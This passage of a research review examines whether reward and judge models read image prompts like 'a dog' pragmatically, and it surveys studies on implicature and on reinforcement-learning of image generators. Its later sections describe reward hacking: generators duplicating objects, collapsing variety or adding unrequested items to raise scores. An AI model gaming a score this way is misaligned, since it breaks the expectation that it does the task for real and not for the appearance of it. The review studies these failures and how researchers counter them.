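| Literal reading, "one" means at least one | No difference | No difference | No difference |
| Literal reading, "one" means exactly one | No difference | One dog | No difference |
| Pragmatic reading | One dog | One dog | No difference, or two dogs slightly better |
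| Taste for pictures with one subject | One dog | One dog | One dog, by the same margin |
| Reaction to the word "one" | No difference | One dog | One dog |

The pragmatic reading might predict a slight preference for two dogs under "at least one dog", because the phrase is unusual and someone who uses it may expect to see more than one. The last row describes a model that responds to "one" but not to "at least". The exhaustive reading makes the same predictions about number as the pragmatic reading. Testing it separately would require adding a cat to some images and comparing "a dog" with a prompt that allows other animals.

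For a reward model, let G(c) be the score of the one-dog image minus the score of the two-dog image under prompt c. The most useful measure is

G("a dog") − G("at least one dog").

A general preference for pictures with one dog raises both terms equally, so it cancels out. Any offset between prompts also cancels out, because each G compares two images under the same prompt. If the difference is clearly above zero, the prompt's wording matters.

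The same calculation works for people's choices. Suppose that 75% of raters choose the one-dog image under "a dog" and 60% choose it under "at least one dog". The odds are 3 to 1 and 1.5 to 1, so they are twice as high under "a dog". The preference that remains under "at least one dog" presumably reflects taste. A study would need about 150 independent choices per prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. A larger study should use many different nouns, since people may have particular expectations about dogs.

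Raters should also score the images one at a time, because a preference for one dog doesn't mean that two are unacceptable. The test should include a fourth prompt, "two dogs", as a control for both raters and models. If a reward model doesn't prefer the two-dog image for that prompt, it probably can't connect number words with what the picture shows, and scoring the images equally for "a dog" would not be evidence of a literal reading.

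It would be best to test the reward model and the raters whose choices trained it on the same images. If changing "a dog" to "at least one dog" affects the raters' choices but not the model's scores, the model has failed to learn something its raters care about. If the change affects neither, the training choices probably didn't reflect an inference from "a dog" to "only one dog" that the model could learn.

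## Whether judge models and reward learners draw pragmatic inferences

Instead of training a reward model, a developer can ask a general vision-language model whether an image fits its prompt. Researchers call a model used this way a judge model. If the whole prompt goes into one question, as with VQAScore, the score for image B (two dogs) depends on whether the judge infers from "a dog" that there should be only one. The studies below test similar inferences, some in text and some with pictures, but none tests that phrase.

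### "Some" and "all" in text

*Are Natural Language Inference Models IMPPRESsive?* (Jeretič, Warstadt and colleagues, 2020) introduced IMPPRES, a set of more than 25,000 sentence pairs. A language model must classify whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For "Jo ate some of the cake" and "Jo ate all of the cake", the logical answer is "neither", but the pragmatic answer is "contradicts".

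The strongest model tested was BERT, which is now very old. On pairs with "some" and "all", 55% of its answers were pragmatic, 36% were logical and 9% fitted neither reading. It treated other pairs of weaker and stronger words, such as "or"/"and" and "good"/"excellent", as synonyms, so it couldn't infer "not excellent" from "good". It didn't consistently interpret numbers such as "two" as either "exactly two" or "at least two".

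The 55% is interesting because the dataset BERT learned this task from seems to contain almost no examples of the inference. Three experts checked 200 random pairs from the dataset's development set, which is separate from its training pairs, and at least two of them agreed on an implicature in only three pairs. Jeretič and colleagues suggest that BERT learned the pattern earlier, from ordinary text whose writers expect readers to draw such inferences. Similarly, a judge or reward model built on a language model could read image prompts pragmatically without being trained to.

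Later language models do better on implied meaning. Hota and Jokinen (2025), in *Implicature in Interaction*, wrote 30 messages that imply what the user is after. By their definitions, for example, "My laptop is slow and keeps crashing" is an indirect request for guidance. They asked 51 people and five language models to sort the messages by whether the user wanted information, wanted guidance or was expressing a feeling. GPT-4o agreed with the most common human answer on 26 messages, GPT-4 on 22, Mistral 7B on 16, Llama 2 on 15 and GPT-3.5 on 10, the average expected from guessing. Larger models generally came closer to the human answers, although GPT-3.5 did worse than Mistral and Llama 2, which have only 7 billion parameters each.

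The participants didn't fully agree either. On the median message, 72% chose the most common answer, so GPT-4o probably matched the majority more often than a typical participant did. All five models are out of date, so these results are a poor guide to current ones.

Training can also make up for a model's small size. In *Understand the Implication*, Sravanthi, Maharaj and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 to 2 billion parameters to decide whether an indirect answer means yes or no. For example, someone who answers "Can you make a cake?" with "Can birds fly?" means yes. Models trained on short written explanations of the reasoning as well as the correct answers were about 11 percentage points more accurate than models trained on the answers alone. The best small model performed about as well as a 70-billion-parameter model without this training. A developer could presumably train a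 judge on explanations of what image prompts convey, but someone would first have to decide what those prompts convey.

### Learning "or" from pictures

A model can also learn a stricter reading than the one in its training data. In *Learning the meanings of function words from grounded language*, Portelance, Frank and Jurafsky (2024) trained small models to answer questions about computer-generated scenes of coloured blocks. In the training data, "or" always included the case where both descriptions applied, so a small metal sphere counted as "small or metal".

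The researchers then asked questions such as "Are there spheres that are small or metal?" about scenes where every sphere was both. Early in training, the models mostly answered "yes", in line with the data. As training continued, they answered "no" increasingly often, and three of the five runs came to favour "no". When the researchers removed every question containing "and" and trained five new models, about 70% of the answers were "yes", and only one run favoured "no".

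Portelance and colleagues conclude that the models had been comparing "or" with "and". This resembles a hearer's reasoning that a speaker who meant both would have said "and". But with only five runs, a difference at least this large in the predicted direction would occur about a quarter of the time even if removing "and" had no effect. The test also used yes/no questions with "or", which the training data did not contain.

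If the effect is real, training data that include both "a dog" and "two dogs" might push a reward model towards reading "a dog" as exactly one dog, even if no label marks an image of two dogs as wrong for "a dog".

### Apples in closed boxes

In *The influence of visual and linguistic cues on ignorance inference*, Cho and Maeng (2025) tested inferences that depend on a picture. Someone who says that at least four students passed an exam usually implies that they don't know the exact number. Linguists call this an ignorance implicature.

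Each picture showed eight boxes, four of which visibly contained an object such as an apple. In one version all the boxes were open, so there were exactly four apples. In the other, two boxes were closed and might have contained more. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to answer "True" or "False" to whether a sentence was appropriate for the picture. The sentences gave the number of apples as four, at least four, or more than three. The researchers ran each of the 70 sets of pictures and sentences ten times.

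"At least four" and "more than three" are true of both pictures, so a judge that uses the literal reading should always accept them. A judge that draws the implicature should accept them more readily when two boxes are closed, because otherwise the speaker has no reason to be imprecise. Cho and Maeng cite a 2022 experiment in which people's ratings of "at least" followed the second pattern.

Gemini accepted both phrases somewhat more often when boxes were closed, but the boxes had no significant overall effect. For GPT-4o, two analyses of the same answers conflict on whether closing the boxes made "at least four" more or less acceptable. The wording had a clearer effect. Both models accepted "at least four" more often than "more than three", which Cho and Maeng take to mean that they associate "at least" more strongly with ignorance. That doesn't follow when all the boxes are open. A judge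 that inferred ignorance from "at least four" should then have rejected it more often, because the four were visible.

The results for plain "four" are more useful for image scoring. The estimates imply that when two boxes were closed, GPT-4o's odds of accepting "There are four apples in the boxes" fell to about a fifth of what they were. If the model had taken "four" to mean "at least four", closing the boxes should have made no difference, since four apples were visible either way. So it seems to have read "four" as "exactly four", as most people do.

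Gemini showed no such drop, and it accepted "four" less often than "at least four" or "more than three". Overcounting would explain this, since a model that counts five apples should accept the last two phrases but reject "four". The researchers had shrunk the pictures to 224 by 224 pixels, which may have made counting harder. A judge that rejects image B may also have miscounted, so it needs the same control as a reward model, a prompt for "two dogs".

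The study had no human participants, and newer models have since replaced both models. But researchers could easily adapt the design to image prompts by asking people and current judge models about the same pictures.

### Sarcasm and plain mismatch

A caption can conflict with a picture on purpose or because it doesn't belong to it. Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026), in *PragMatch*, tested whether models can tell the difference. They paired each of 1,000 images from a sarcasm dataset with its original sarcastic caption, a literal description, and a mismatched caption taken from a similar-looking image. Four small open models, from 2024 and 2025, had to say whether each caption was sarcastic. Two people also judged a sample of 400 captions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

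| Judge | Sarcastic captions | Mismatched captions | Both correct for the same image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 7.7 | 98.0 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.9 | 99.3 | 13.4 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 62.5 | 85.9 | 50.6 |
| Idefics2-8B | 10.4 | 96.7 | 10.2 |
| People | 71.5 | 100.0 | 71.5 |

Guessing would get both captions right 25% of the time, and three of the models did worse because they almost always answered that the caption was not sarcastic. If Qwen's answers to the two captions were unrelated, it would get both right 13.8% of the time (0.139 × 0.993), which is very close to its actual score.

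Qwen's probabilities separated sarcastic captions from mismatched ones much better than its answers did. When the researchers scored each caption by comparing the probabilities Qwen gave to "Yes" and "No", a randomly chosen sarcastic caption scored higher than a randomly chosen mismatched one 90% of the time. Its answers were less informative because its threshold for saying "Yes" was far too high. Similarly, a judge that answers "Yes" to both image A and image B may give "Yes" a higher probability for A, so a test that records only the answers could miss a pragmatic preference.

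PragMatch doesn't separate sarcasm from mismatch as cleanly as its design suggests. A simple classifier given only the captions got both right for 99.3% of the images, presumably because people wrote the sarcastic captions and a language model wrote the others. LLaVA's score for getting both right rose from 50.6% with the image to 71.6% without it.

The tests with edited captions are more convincing because the image and the rest of the caption stay the same. Mukhametsharip and colleagues added a few words that hinted at sarcasm to the mismatched captions, presenting the words as text found in the image. LLaVA's accuracy on these captions fell from 85.9% to 9.4%, apparently because it responded to the added words rather than to how the caption related to the picture. Detecting sarcasm is very different from checking the number of dogs in a photograph, but a judge could use similar shortcuts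 when it scores generated images.

### A learner that notices what people leave out

These studies test whether a model already draws an inference. Other researchers have built the inference into a system that learns what a person wants, and compared it with a more literal system on the same task. Such a task is closer to that of a reward model, which also has to work out people's preferences from limited evidence.

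Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, used a game in which a learner controls a robot that collects coloured shapes worth different numbers of points. Only the teacher can see what the shapes are worth, and the teacher sends the learner chat messages between rounds. The researchers first recorded 104 pairs of people playing ten rounds each, then recruited 148 more people to teach artificial learners.

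The literal learner and the pragmatic learner both assume that

ζ = f·w + noise,

where ζ is how positive or negative a message sounds, f records which features it refers to, and w contains the unknown values of those features. Suppose the teacher writes only "pink circles". The words sound neutral, so the literal learner sets ζ to 0 and in effect concludes that pink circles are worth nothing. The pragmatic learner assumes that the teacher mentioned them because they are good, and sets ζ to 15. After every message, it also lowers its estimates for everything the teacher didn't mention, using a ζ of −30.

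With live teachers, the literal learner earned 34.7% of the highest possible score on average and the pragmatic learner earned 42.8%. Human learners had earned 44.3%, but they had the advantage of seeing their score after each round. A neural network trained on the recorded games earned 35.0%, about the same as the literal learner. The messages contained information that the network hadn't learned to use, perhaps because its training data came from only 388 rounds, which the researchers expanded with variations. Reward models trained on image choices may have the same problem on a larger scale.

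The assumption about "pink circles" suits image prompts well. A user who writes "a photo of a dog" expresses no enthusiasm for dogs but clearly wants one in the image. The penalty for unmentioned features is closer to the exhaustive reading, and would count against the cat in image C. The experiment added both assumptions at once, so it doesn't show how much the penalty contributed.

The penalty also suits this game unusually well. The game had only nine combinations of colour and shape, and colour determined whether an object gained or lost points, so most of the objects a teacher didn't mention were presumably not worth collecting.

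### What wording adds to a choice

People's wording can also show why they chose something. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) studied this with a flight-booking game. One player received preferences over eight features, such as airline, price and number of stops, and described which of three flights they wanted. The researchers collected 2,568 messages and tested how well a model could use them to predict the best choice among new flights.

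Suppose the player asks for "the JetBlue flight", which is also the most expensive. The choice alone suggests that the player may like expensive flights. The wording suggests that they chose it for the airline, since they could have called it "the expensive flight".

Lin and colleagues compared three versions of their model. The version that used only the player's intended flight predicted 52.8% of the new choices correctly, compared with 33% for guessing. The version that treated the wording as a direct description of the player's preferences reached 57.8%, and one that combined the two reached 59.1%. All three versions model how a speaker chooses words, so the results don't compare a literal learner with a pragmatic one. They do show that the wording carries information about the player's preferences that the choice of flight doesn't.

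Image reward models usually learn from raters' choices without the reasons for them, so asking raters for a short reason would help. But reasons can be ambiguous too. For example, someone who asks for "the cheap JetBlue flight" may like JetBlue in general or may just be identifying a flight.

### Is a prompt an instruction or a description?

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *How to talk so AI will learn*, distinguished two kinds of message in a game about picking mushrooms, whose value depended on their features. An instruction names the mushroom to pick, such as the spotted red one. A description states the value of a feature, such as one point for spots. Participants saw a patch of mushrooms and advised tourists visiting it. Some tourists would then visit one or three more patches, which the participants couldn't see. The 99 participants in the analysis produced 2,772 messages,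 mostly instructions for tourists visiting a single patch and descriptions for those visiting more.

The researchers then calculated how well different listeners would choose in future patches after each message. A literal listener follows an instruction but learns nothing general from it, and accepts a description as a fact about one feature. A pragmatic listener works out which values would have led a helpful speaker to choose that message. The literal listener earned an average reward of 0.79, while the best pragmatic listener, which also estimated how far ahead the speaker was planning, averaged 0.94. Two other pragmatic listeners assumed the speaker was planning for a fixed number of patches and averaged 0.83 and 0.91, so a wrong assumption about the speaker reduced the benefit.

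The gains came mainly from instructions, which makes sense because the listener has to infer general information from an instruction, while a description states it. The pragmatic listener was partly wrong about how people use descriptions. It predicted that speakers would exaggerate a feature's value when this would lead the tourist to better mushrooms, but participants regularly chose the true value.

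In the earlier robot game, by contrast, the pragmatic assumptions helped most with descriptive messages. When the researchers trained the learners only on recorded descriptive messages, the pragmatic learner scored 58.2% and the literal learner 40.6%. Whether pragmatic inference helps with a kind of message seems to depend on how well the learner's assumptions match what speakers do.

A description in the mushroom game's sense would convey how much the user values each feature, as in "I never want more than one animal in a picture". An image prompt like "a photo of a dog", typed to get one picture, describes a scene but not those values, so it is closer to an instruction. By analogy, a system should gain from reading it pragmatically.

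The analogy is imperfect, though, because an image prompt leaves many possibilities open from the start, whereas each instruction in the game named exactly one kind of mushroom. The literal listener could follow an instruction perfectly whenever that mushroom was available, and the pragmatic listener did better only at later choices. With an image prompt, the first image has to either include the second dog or leave it out. The mushroom result is therefore weaker evidence about whether image B is faithful than about learning a user's tastes, such as whether someone who asked for a watercolour of a dog will want the next picture in watercolour too.

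All three games also used short, fixed lists of features and preferences assigned by the researchers, and none involved scoring generated pictures. But in image scoring too, a system's assumptions about how people express themselves probably affect what it learns from the same words. A reward learner that treated everything unmentioned as unwanted could conclude from thousands of dog prompts that people dislike grass. One that drew no conclusions from omissions would never learn from prompts alone that a second dog is worse than grass.

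## What happens when image generators are trained on these scores

A generator trained on a score that penalizes anything not in the prompt may learn to leave out ordinary details, such as the grass under a dog. If the score checks only that requested things are present, the generator may learn to add extra copies of them, such as several dogs when the user wanted one.

### How a score changes a generator

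*A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) outlines a common procedure. The generator produces a group of images for one prompt, each from different random noise, and a reward model or a fixed rule scores them. The software subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the generator to make images with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely, and repeats the process with new images.

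Suppose four images for "a photo of a dog" are alike except that three show one dog and the fourth shows two. The reward model scores the fourth 0.08 points lower. After the division, each one-dog image gets 0.58 and the two-dog image gets −1.73. A gap of 3 points would give the same results, so when nothing else varies, this method treats a slight preference like a strong one. Real groups vary in many other ways, so a small gap counts for less.

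*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used this procedure to train Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on a reward based on GenEval, and the model's GenEval score rose from 63% to 95%. The reward seems stricter than the benchmark because it gives credit for colour or position only if the number of objects is correct. An image with two dogs to the right of a teddy bear could therefore pass the benchmark but receive no reward in training. The training set had no prompts for a single object, such as "a photo of a dog".

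Liu and colleagues also penalised the generator for moving too far from its original version. When they trained on PickScore without this penalty, image quality did not drop, but the variety of images collapsed. Given a prompt that asks only for a dog, such a generator would presumably produce much the same breed, pose and background every time.

### Scores that rise while the match gets worse

Reward hacking occurs when training raises a score but worsens the results by the standard the score stands in for. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* by training the generator Janus-Pro on several rewards: HPSv2, an object detector, a vision-language model that judges whether an image matches its prompt, and a combination of HPSv2 and the detector.

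Training on HPSv2 raised scores for beauty but lowered the scores from the detector and the matching model. The resulting images had vivid, over-saturated colours and apparently showed less of what the prompts asked for. Training on the detector or the matching model had the opposite effect. It produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, which were often duplicated or distorted, as in some of the published images for "a photo of a cow". If a detector only has to find a cow, a second one does not lower the score.

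Hong and colleagues then checked whether existing rewards penalise malformed objects. They collected 202 pairs of images, each with a well-formed image and a malformed one for the same prompt. HPSv2 scored the well-formed image higher in 108 pairs, little better than guessing. The detector gave equal scores in 143 pairs, so it would probably also score image D, the three-legged dog, the same as image A. ImageReward was the most accurate existing model, at 68%.

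It is less clear that training made the images worse overall. On a separate benchmark scored by GPT-4o, HPSv2 training lowered both realism and consistency with the prompt for the larger version of Janus-Pro, but raised both for the smaller one. For the smaller version, the main problem may be that training with this reward did not remove existing distortions.

A reward model can also favour one look regardless of the prompt. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a prompt for minimalism that produced an oily, over-rendered image, which the reward model scored highly but a person scored low. Training on such a reward pushes the generator towards that look for every prompt. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) illustrates reward hacking with simple animal prompts and gives its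 usual signs as a loss of variety and repetitive structures.

### Popular generators and faithful ones

Long prompts leave fewer details open, but they also give a generator more details to get wrong. *Arena-T2I Hard* (Ban, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built from 310 long prompts, averaging about 430 words, that people had submitted to Arena, a public site where users vote between images from different generators. The benchmark scores images using question lists like those of Davidsonian Scene Graph, with about 30 yes/no questions per prompt.

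The best of 11 systems, Google's Gemini 3 Pro image model, satisfied 85.5% of the questions, and the worst satisfied 52.3%. The same systems scored between 89% and 97% on DPG-Bench, an older benchmark with shorter prompts.

Popularity on Arena's public leaderboard was an unreliable guide to these faithfulness scores. Across all 11 systems, the rank correlation was about 0.64, with the same three systems leading both lists and the same one coming last. Among the seven in between, it was about −0.4, so popularity doesn't help in choosing between them. For example, Recraft V4 came fourth for faithfulness but was 29th on the leaderboard, while HunyuanImage 3.0 came tenth for faithfulness but was 15th on the leaderboard.

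Ban and colleagues conclude that people sometimes prefer a beautiful image to one that follows the prompt closely. Differences in the prompts could also explain part of the mismatch, because the votes cover everything users submit, while the benchmark contains only very long and complicated prompts.

The questions cover only what the prompt mentions or implies, so an image full of unrequested objects could still get a perfect score.

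### Training on preference or presence alone

Ban and colleagues also trained generators on 10,000 Arena prompts and tested them on 1,000 others. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on HPSv3 alone raised its HPSv3 score by 33% but lowered its faithfulness score by about 14%. One would expect this from a reward model that matches words to pictures less well than the model it was built from.

Training on a preference model can evidently make a generator less faithful, but the effect depends on the generator. On the 310 hard prompts, HPSv3 training lowered the faithfulness of Stable Diffusion from 0.328 to 0.281, but raised that of another generator, FLUX.1-dev, from 0.446 to 0.468. The FLUX run had no penalty for drifting from the original model, so such a penalty can't explain why its faithfulness didn't fall.

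Training on the questions alone improved Stable Diffusion's faithfulness score by 8% but didn't raise its preference scores. Combining the questions with PickScore worked better, reaching 0.405 for Stable Diffusion and 0.529 for FLUX on the hard prompts. In a blind test, people preferred images from the Stable Diffusion model trained on both over those from the HPSv3-trained one in 63% of 189 comparisons. They preferred its images to the untrained model's in 56% of 760 comparisons, a modest improvement.

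### Penalising additions only when the prompt calls for it

Some of the same researchers added absence checks in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, published in October 2026. Their main experiments trained FLUX.2-dev, a newer generator, on three rewards with equal weight:

- a preference score, either from PickScore or from a model trained on Arena votes
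- presence checks, with about 182,000 questions for 10,000 prompts
- absence checks, with about 26,000 questions worded so that "yes" means the image complies.

The absence checks address a side effect of the preference and presence rewards. A generator can make a requested thing easier to recognise by adding a more obvious version of it. One prompt asked for children's toys to appear only as ghostly shapes in the steam from a cup of tea. The generator trained on those two rewards also put a solid wooden horse on the table. This is the same kind of mistake as the unwanted dragon on the dragon-shaped island, but here training on a score encouraged it.

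Applying absence checks to every prompt removed some of these additions but also harmless detail. In one example, the background became flat white. *Enhancing Reward Models for High-quality Image Generation* (2025) describes a related problem with older similarity scores such as CLIP's, which tend to penalise good images for containing details beyond the prompt. It proposes a score that rewards an image for expressing the text and doesn't penalise additions. That would suit prompts that leave room for invention but wouldn't help with the wooden horse.

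The October researchers instead had a language model label each training prompt by how open it is to additions:

| Label | Number of prompts | Example | Absence questions written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3,140 | "top down pixel trader space ship with no background" | Stated exclusions, background, style, and a general question about unrequested objects and scenery |
| Neutral | 4,443 | A scene of Seattle in the style of Richard Scarry, with three named landmarks or vehicles | Only constraints that the prompt states |
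| Open | 2,405 | "cat in red moccasins" | None |

The labelling failed for the other 12 prompts. In the final method, the absence reward applies only to strict prompts. A generator can therefore add a garden to the cat in moccasins without losing reward, but it loses reward if it adds a planet behind the spaceship.

A prompt can receive the label without containing an explicit "no". A request for a minimalist image doesn't prohibit any particular object, but the researchers point out that unnecessary objects would spoil the requested simplicity. This is a pragmatic inference, and the reward reflects it only where the classifier predicts that users mean it.

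### Did the labels help?

To test the method, a judge model compared images from each trained generator with images from the original FLUX.2-dev on 1,000 prompts. It saw every pair in both orders. A win rate of 0.5 means that the trained generator did no better than the original. The researchers used Gemini 3.5 Flash as the main judge and GPT-5.4 as a second one:

| Rewards used in training | Gemini, Arena preference model | Gemini, PickScore | GPT-5.4, Arena preference model | GPT-5.4, PickScore |
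|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 0.507 | 0.461 | 0.417 | 0.517 |
| Preference and presence | 0.589 | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.537 |
| With absence checks on every prompt | 0.605 | 0.520 | 0.556 | 0.499 |
| With absence checks on strict prompts only | 0.642 | 0.581 | 0.562 | 0.611 |

Restricting the absence checks to strict prompts raised the win rate in all four columns. When Gemini was the judge, the rate rose from 0.605 to 0.642 with the Arena preference model and from 0.520 to 0.581 with PickScore. When GPT-5.4 was the judge, it barely rose with the Arena model but rose a lot with PickScore.

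The second row shows the results with no absence checks. With PickScore, checking every prompt for additions was worse than checking none, according to both judges. A further test on 791 prompts from another source had a similar result. The win rate was 0.556 without absence checks, 0.499 with checks on every prompt and 0.563 with checks on strict prompts only. Much of the benefit of the labels may therefore come from avoiding the harm of checking every prompt.

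These results are evidence that whether unmentioned things should be absent depends on the prompt. Applying the exhaustive reading to every prompt made the generator worse in several comparisons, while ignoring additions altogether lost some of the improvement on requests that rule them out. The results also fit the view that prompts are requests, and that leaving something out often means only that the user doesn't mind whether it appears.

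The published method doesn't make clear what "every prompt" meant, which weakens the evidence. Open prompts had no absence questions. If the researchers kept the same questions when they removed the restriction, every image for an open prompt would have received the same absence reward, and subtracting the group average would have cancelled it. The two runs would then have differed mainly on neutral prompts, and the comparison would provide little evidence about prompts like "cat in red moccasins". If they instead wrote a full set of questions for every prompt, the comparison would test the exhaustive reading more directly. The white background suggests they did this, but it isn't conclusive.

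### Do people agree with the labels?

Two authors labelled 400 test prompts without seeing the classifier's answers. Their agreed labels matched the classifier's on 77.8% of prompts. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.66. The labels matched on 89.5% of prompts when the only distinction was whether a prompt was strict or not, which is the distinction that controls the reward.

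Most of the disagreements were between neutral and open, which doesn't affect the reward. The most serious were on eight prompts that the authors considered open and the classifier labelled strict. In training, this mistake would penalise a generator for additions that the prompt invites.

The agreement shows that a model can apply the researchers' categories fairly well. It doesn't show that the categories match what users wanted, since the researchers hadn't written the prompts and had only the text to judge from. Showing users an image with an unrequested object and asking whether they mind would be more informative.

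### Exploits that remained

The researchers examined 205 failures of their best generator at this stage and found two recurring faults. It added garbled text that nobody asked for, and it turned requested illustrations into photographs. In one case, when prompted for the style of the Swedish children's illustrator Elsa Beskow, the trained generator produced something close to a photograph, while the original model kept the style.

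To address both faults, the researchers cancelled any positive preference reward for an image that showed either one, but gave no extra reward for avoiding them. They checked for photographic style only when the prompt asked for a different style. When they tried rewarding the absence of a fault instead, the win rate was 0.526, compared with 0.635, for the Arena preference model and Gemini as judge. Directly rewarding the generator for passing a check apparently gives it another score to exploit.

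Averaging the parameters of the generators trained with and without these checks gave the best result, a win rate of 0.660. Arena users voted on images from the averaged generator without knowing which generator had made them. It was rated 69 points above the original FLUX.2-dev, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons, so people seem to prefer the results of the whole method. But Arena users never voted on a version with absence checks on every prompt, so the evidence for the labels themselves comes only from judge models.

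The differences between judges are one reason for caution. Another is that each figure comes from one training run, with one random seed, and from the best of five saved versions of the generator. For the Arena preference model and Gemini, the 95% intervals were 0.580 to 0.630 with checks on every prompt and 0.617 to 0.666 with checks on strict prompts. These intervals reflect uncertainty about the choice of test prompts, not how much the result might change if the researchers trained the generator again.

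### What this means for the dog prompt

The prompts in this study are a poor sample of short, open requests because the researchers filtered out underspecified one-liners from the training set, with instructions to reject anything extremely short or generic. Some short prompts seem to have got through, such as "Cat in red moccasins", but "a photo of a dog" would almost certainly have been rejected. A generator trained on unfiltered prompts did 3.6 percentage points worse.

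Arena similarly removed about 15% of prompts from its leaderboard data as noise, because underspecified or malformed prompts can distort the rankings. Many of the removed prompts were not image requests; some were instructions to write a CV, for example. But a filter that also removes brief, sensible prompts discards the cases where people have to rely most on what is left unsaid.

In the tests, a language model also expanded each prompt before the generators received it, while the judge saw the original. The win rates therefore don't show how the trained generators would handle a short prompt without that expansion.

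A single label for the whole prompt is also too coarse for the dog images. The classifier would probably label "a photo of a dog" neutral or open. The absence reward would then be off for the cat in image C, which seems defensible, but also for the second dog in image B. With a strict label, the general question about unrequested objects might penalize both the cat and a dog bowl.

A classifier could give separate labels for added scenery, other animals and extra instances of the main subject, instead of one label for the whole prompt. The reward could then penalise the second dog but not the grass.
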